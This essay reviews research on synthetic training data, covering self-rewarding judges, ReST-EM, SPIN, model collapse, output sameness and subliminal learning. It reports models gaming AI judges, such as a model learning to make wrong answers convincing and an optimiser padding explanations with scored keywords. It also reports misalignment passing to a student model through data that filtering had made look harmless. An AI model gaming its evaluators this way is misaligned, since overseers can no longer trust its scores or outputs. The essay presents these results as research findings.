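Training left the number of right answers almost unchanged, but the model now accepted about 91% of the wrong ones. It had learned to make more convincing mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the inflation disappeared. (ReST-EM, another method in the post, also checks answers this way.)

This was close to a worst case, because Zhou made the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could write out its reasoning and got 76–88% right, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

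Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong ones got through. Stronger judges might do better. The largest judge Zhou tried had only 14 billion parameters, and *RLSR* (2025) found small judges easy to fool but GPT-4o hard to fool.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for self-judging by analysing a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the model's own log-probability for it. Training on this reward makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. That helps if the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, but it would make the model worse if those percentages were reversed.

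The best remedy so far is to make the judge work out its own answer first. In Zhou's experiment, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when a prompt told it to redo the calculation. Making it commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut this to about 1%, because it then had to make the same mistake independently to accept a wrong answer. But this only works for questions with a definite answer. It wouldn't help much in judging whether a refusal is too preachy, which is the kind of judgement Constitutional AI needs.

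For those questions, the obvious check is to compare some of the labels with human ones, but a small sample can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54. An automatic optimiser also learned to raise its scores by filling explanations with keywords that the judge scored highly.

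Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. Random mistakes partly cancel out with enough human labels, but more labels from a biased judge only reinforce the bias. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback because it is cheap, and expects larger projects to add human labels later. The leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

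## The post's claims about quality and risk, tested

Yan makes four general claims near the start of the post: synthetic data is often better and more varied than what human annotators write, self-improvement can't take a model beyond its initial abilities, self-improvement can also amplify biases and errors, and synthetic data avoids privacy and copyright problems. The first claim holds up fairly well where a program can check the answers, but it is too broad otherwise. Some of the post's own examples contradict the last claim.

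### Is synthetic data better than human data?

The post's best evidence is ReST-EM, a Google DeepMind method. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained PaLM 2 models on their own solutions to 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. Each round works like this:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each maths problem, or 64 to each programming problem.
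2. A program discards maths solutions with the wrong final answer and code that fails its tests.
3. The researchers keep at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.
4. They finetune the original pretrained model on these, and the finetuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

For a fair comparison with human data, the experiment used about 5,000 maths questions that the model had solved at least once. Finetuning on one of the model's own correct solutions per question, chosen at random, gave a better result than finetuning on one human-written solution per question.

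Yan concludes that the synthetic solutions were of higher quality. That seems doubtful, because the program checks only the final answer, and some solutions may have reached it by bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that the model's solutions are more "in-distribution", meaning closer to what the model would write anyway. They also found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's solutions than from human ones. So the solutions needn't come from the model being trained, though two PaLM 2 models may well write alike.

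Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, got the opposite result on tasks without such a check. They gave GPT-3.5 a passage and had it write either a claim with a label (such as true or false) or a question with an answer. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on mixtures of these synthetic examples and human ones, keeping the total number fixed. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot of harm. With 5,000 training examples, models did reliably better when 125 came from humans than when none did.

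They also estimated how much synthetic data it would take to match 200 extra human examples. For this they fitted a curve in which accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data:

accuracy = a + b log(n)

On such a curve, each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If a doubling adds half a point, a gain of three points takes six doublings, or 64 times as much data, so small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in quantity. On WANLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, matching the 200 human examples took more than 17,000 synthetic ones. But the median estimate was only 237 for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA, which has questions about stories. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally.

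(WANLI's "human" examples actually began as GPT-3 output, which crowdworkers revised and labelled. What people added there was largely the checking.)

The two studies probably differ largely because only one checked the model's answers. In ReST-EM, people supplied the problems and the correct answers or tests, and the model wrote only the working. In the other study, GPT-3.5 wrote both the questions and the answers, and nothing caught its mistakes. The same was true of Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, where only about half of the examples were fully correct. Those datasets were useful, but it would be odd to call them better than human data.

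### Is it more varied?

Ashok and May's results partly support Yan on variety. Synthetic claims had fewer duplicates than human-written ones in every fact-checking dataset (5.5% compared with 20% in FEVER), but synthetic questions had more duplicates in three of the four question-answering datasets. The synthetic data did worse than the human data even where it was clearly more varied, so variety alone doesn't help much.

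Later research has mostly found that models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

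These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar human answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In their tests, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain the whole effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river.

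Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied the missing human baseline, using 23 open-weight models and 390 prompts in 13 languages:

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, since one person can't give 50 independent answers to the same question. There were only about three human answers per prompt, but the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. So the sameness seems real, though smaller than the first paper implied.

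This matters less for synthetic data than it might seem, because developers rarely ask the same question repeatedly. Self-Instruct varies the examples in the prompt and rejects near-copies. Microsoft's WizardLM, another method in the post, has GPT-3.5 rewrite instructions to make them harder or to cover new topics. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increases measured variety. Using several models to generate the data may also help, judging by figures from Davey and colleagues.

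### Can a model outgrow its initial abilities?

SPIN, short for self-play finetuning, is a good test of Yan's second claim. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already gone through instruction-tuning. In each round the model answers prompts from its old training data, and then trains to prefer the dataset's answer to its own. For the dataset's answer y and the model's answer y′, the penalty is

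log(1 + e^−g), where g = λ[log(p(y)/pₜ(y)) − log(p(y′)/pₜ(y′))]

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, pₜ is that probability at the start of the round, and λ is a constant. This is the DPO penalty from Self-Rewarding Language Models, except that the dataset's answer is always the preferred one, so the method needs no judge.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that it has no current data, but buses have historically been the most popular. The model first answered that 55% use cars and 23% public transport, figures it had probably made up. After one round of training, it dropped the percentages and described the options in general terms.

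Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and more than half of the gain came in the first round. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training settles only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. The dataset, rather than the model's initial ability, therefore limits how much the model can improve, which seems to contradict Yan.

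But they describe the answers in UltraChat, the dataset they used, as human. UltraChat consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's API, so the experiment was closer to distillation than to self-improvement. It shows that a model can learn from answers better than its own, which Yan never disputed.

On 16 March 2024, Yan added an update to the post saying that SPIN "may not work that well nor be worth the effort" in practice. He gave no reasons and only pointed to the comments on a tweet, but later results support him. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues ran SPIN for five rounds with 50,000 examples and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. The average started at 38.56, peaked at 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. Ordinary finetuning on 50,000 examples reached 40.65 with much less work.

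They trace the instability to the penalty. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the two logarithms cancel, g is 0 and the penalty is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every possible model, so it can no longer guide training. Their version, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, written by the model before any of this training, and also rewards the model for preferring its recent answer to that one. This second comparison still provides a signal after the first has faded. T-SPIN also drops pₜ, because an answer can become more likely than it was in the last round and still be less likely than the model's own. Its average rose in every round, to 43.47.

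Repeated rounds caused problems for ReST-EM too. On programming problems, test scores fell after the first round while training scores kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model was overfitting, learning the particular training problems instead of how to program. Maths had about three times as many problems, and its scores kept rising slightly for longer. The larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

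ReST-EM also has a more basic limit, because a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. The biggest gains came on problems it already solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Still, when the trained and untrained models both got many attempts at each problem, the trained one solved more, so it hadn't merely become more consistent. Yan's limit is a reasonable rule of thumb if "initial abilities" includes what the model can do only occasionally.

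### Do errors build up?

Yan's third claim already has some support from the small Llama that learned to repeat its goodbyes and the Qwen model that learned to approve its own wrong answers. The post doesn't discuss model collapse, the best-known form of this worry, in which quality declines as each generation of models trains on the output of the one before.

Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a model uses a rare expression once in every 1,000 sentences, and the next model trains on 1,000 of its sentences. The chance that the expression doesn't appear in them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the expression is missing, the next model has no example to learn from and will probably use it even less. Over many generations the rare material disappears, and each model's mistakes add to the loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when the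 training data is entirely synthetic.

But developers can keep the real data, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulates alongside it instead of replacing it. The final model may still do worse than one trained only on real data, according to evidence cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulation only delays collapse, or in which mixing real and synthetic data doesn't prevent it. Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. A model that gets somewhat worse and then stays there may count as collapsed under some definitions but not others.

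Most of the methods in the post run for only a few rounds and use some human material. ReST-EM also restarts from the original pretrained model each round, which should stop some errors from accumulating. Collapse is a more serious concern for pretraining on web data that contains more and more model-written text.

### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Filtering, the usual defence against bad synthetic data, may not catch everything. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in a strict number format and finetuned a student on the rest. The student then showed a much stronger preference for owls. The version published in *Nature* used GPT-4.1 models. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students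 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had it write out its reasoning and kept only examples with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. A student trained on those examples still became misaligned.

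The effect generally required the teacher and student to have the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected another GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, which suggests the signal is a statistical pattern specific to the model rather than a hidden message. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher.

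This makes self-improvement more likely to pass on bad habits than distillation from another company's model. ReST-EM, for instance, finetunes a base model on the output of a finetuned version of the same model. If that version had learned to cheat on tests, the base model might pick up the habit even if wrong answers were discarded.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full finetuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they finetuned the whole model.

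The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The effect is thus much more fragile than the original results suggest. But Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's finetuning service, where the effect had been strongest, so their explanation may not cover the most worrying cases.

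### Privacy, copyright and terms of service

Yan says that synthetic data "sidesteps privacy and copyright concerns" because it doesn't rely on user data or possibly copyrighted content. This is true of AlphaGeometry, whose proofs come from random premises and fixed rules, but the concerns remain for several other methods in the post. Vicuna, one of the distillation examples, is a Llama model finetuned on 125,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. WRAP paraphrases web pages, and instruction backtranslation uses web passages as its answers, so the source text for both may be copyrighted.

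Even when a model writes all the examples, the privacy problem may only have moved to that model's training data. Ashok and May note that the generating models learned from huge, poorly documented collections of web text, which makes it hard to protect the people whose data is in them. Biases and offensive material in those collections can also affect the synthetic data. Having a model write the examples spares developers from collecting personal data themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that the examples contain none.

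Besides ByteDance's suspension, Yan gives a second example of the legal and reputational risks of distillation: the lead author on BERT, an influential Google language model, resigned over concerns that Google's chatbot Bard was using data from ChatGPT. Yan describes these only as concerns and doesn't establish that Google had used the data.

Self-improvement doesn't automatically avoid another provider's terms of service. In SPIN, the model generates its own losing answers, but the winning answers in the original experiment came from OpenAI's API. A company that repeated the experiment would still have to check OpenAI's terms, so developers need to know where the seed data came from as well as which model wrote the rest.

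### Synthetic defects in test data

In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (November 2025), Yan took a more critical view of one kind of synthetic data. Developers need examples of bad output to test whether an evaluator, a model that checks a product's output for faults, agrees with human labels. Yan recommends at least 50 to 100 failures in a set of more than 200. A popular way to get them is to ask a strong model to write faulty answers on purpose. Yan calls these "problematic" because the faults tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle. An evaluator tuned on them may miss the messier failures that real users encounter.

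Yan prefers to have a smaller, weaker model attempt the task as well as it can, and to collect its mistakes. This advice concerns data for testing and adjusting evaluators, not for training the models in the 2024 post, and it doesn't retract anything in that post. By the post's definition, the weaker model's mistakes are also synthetic data.
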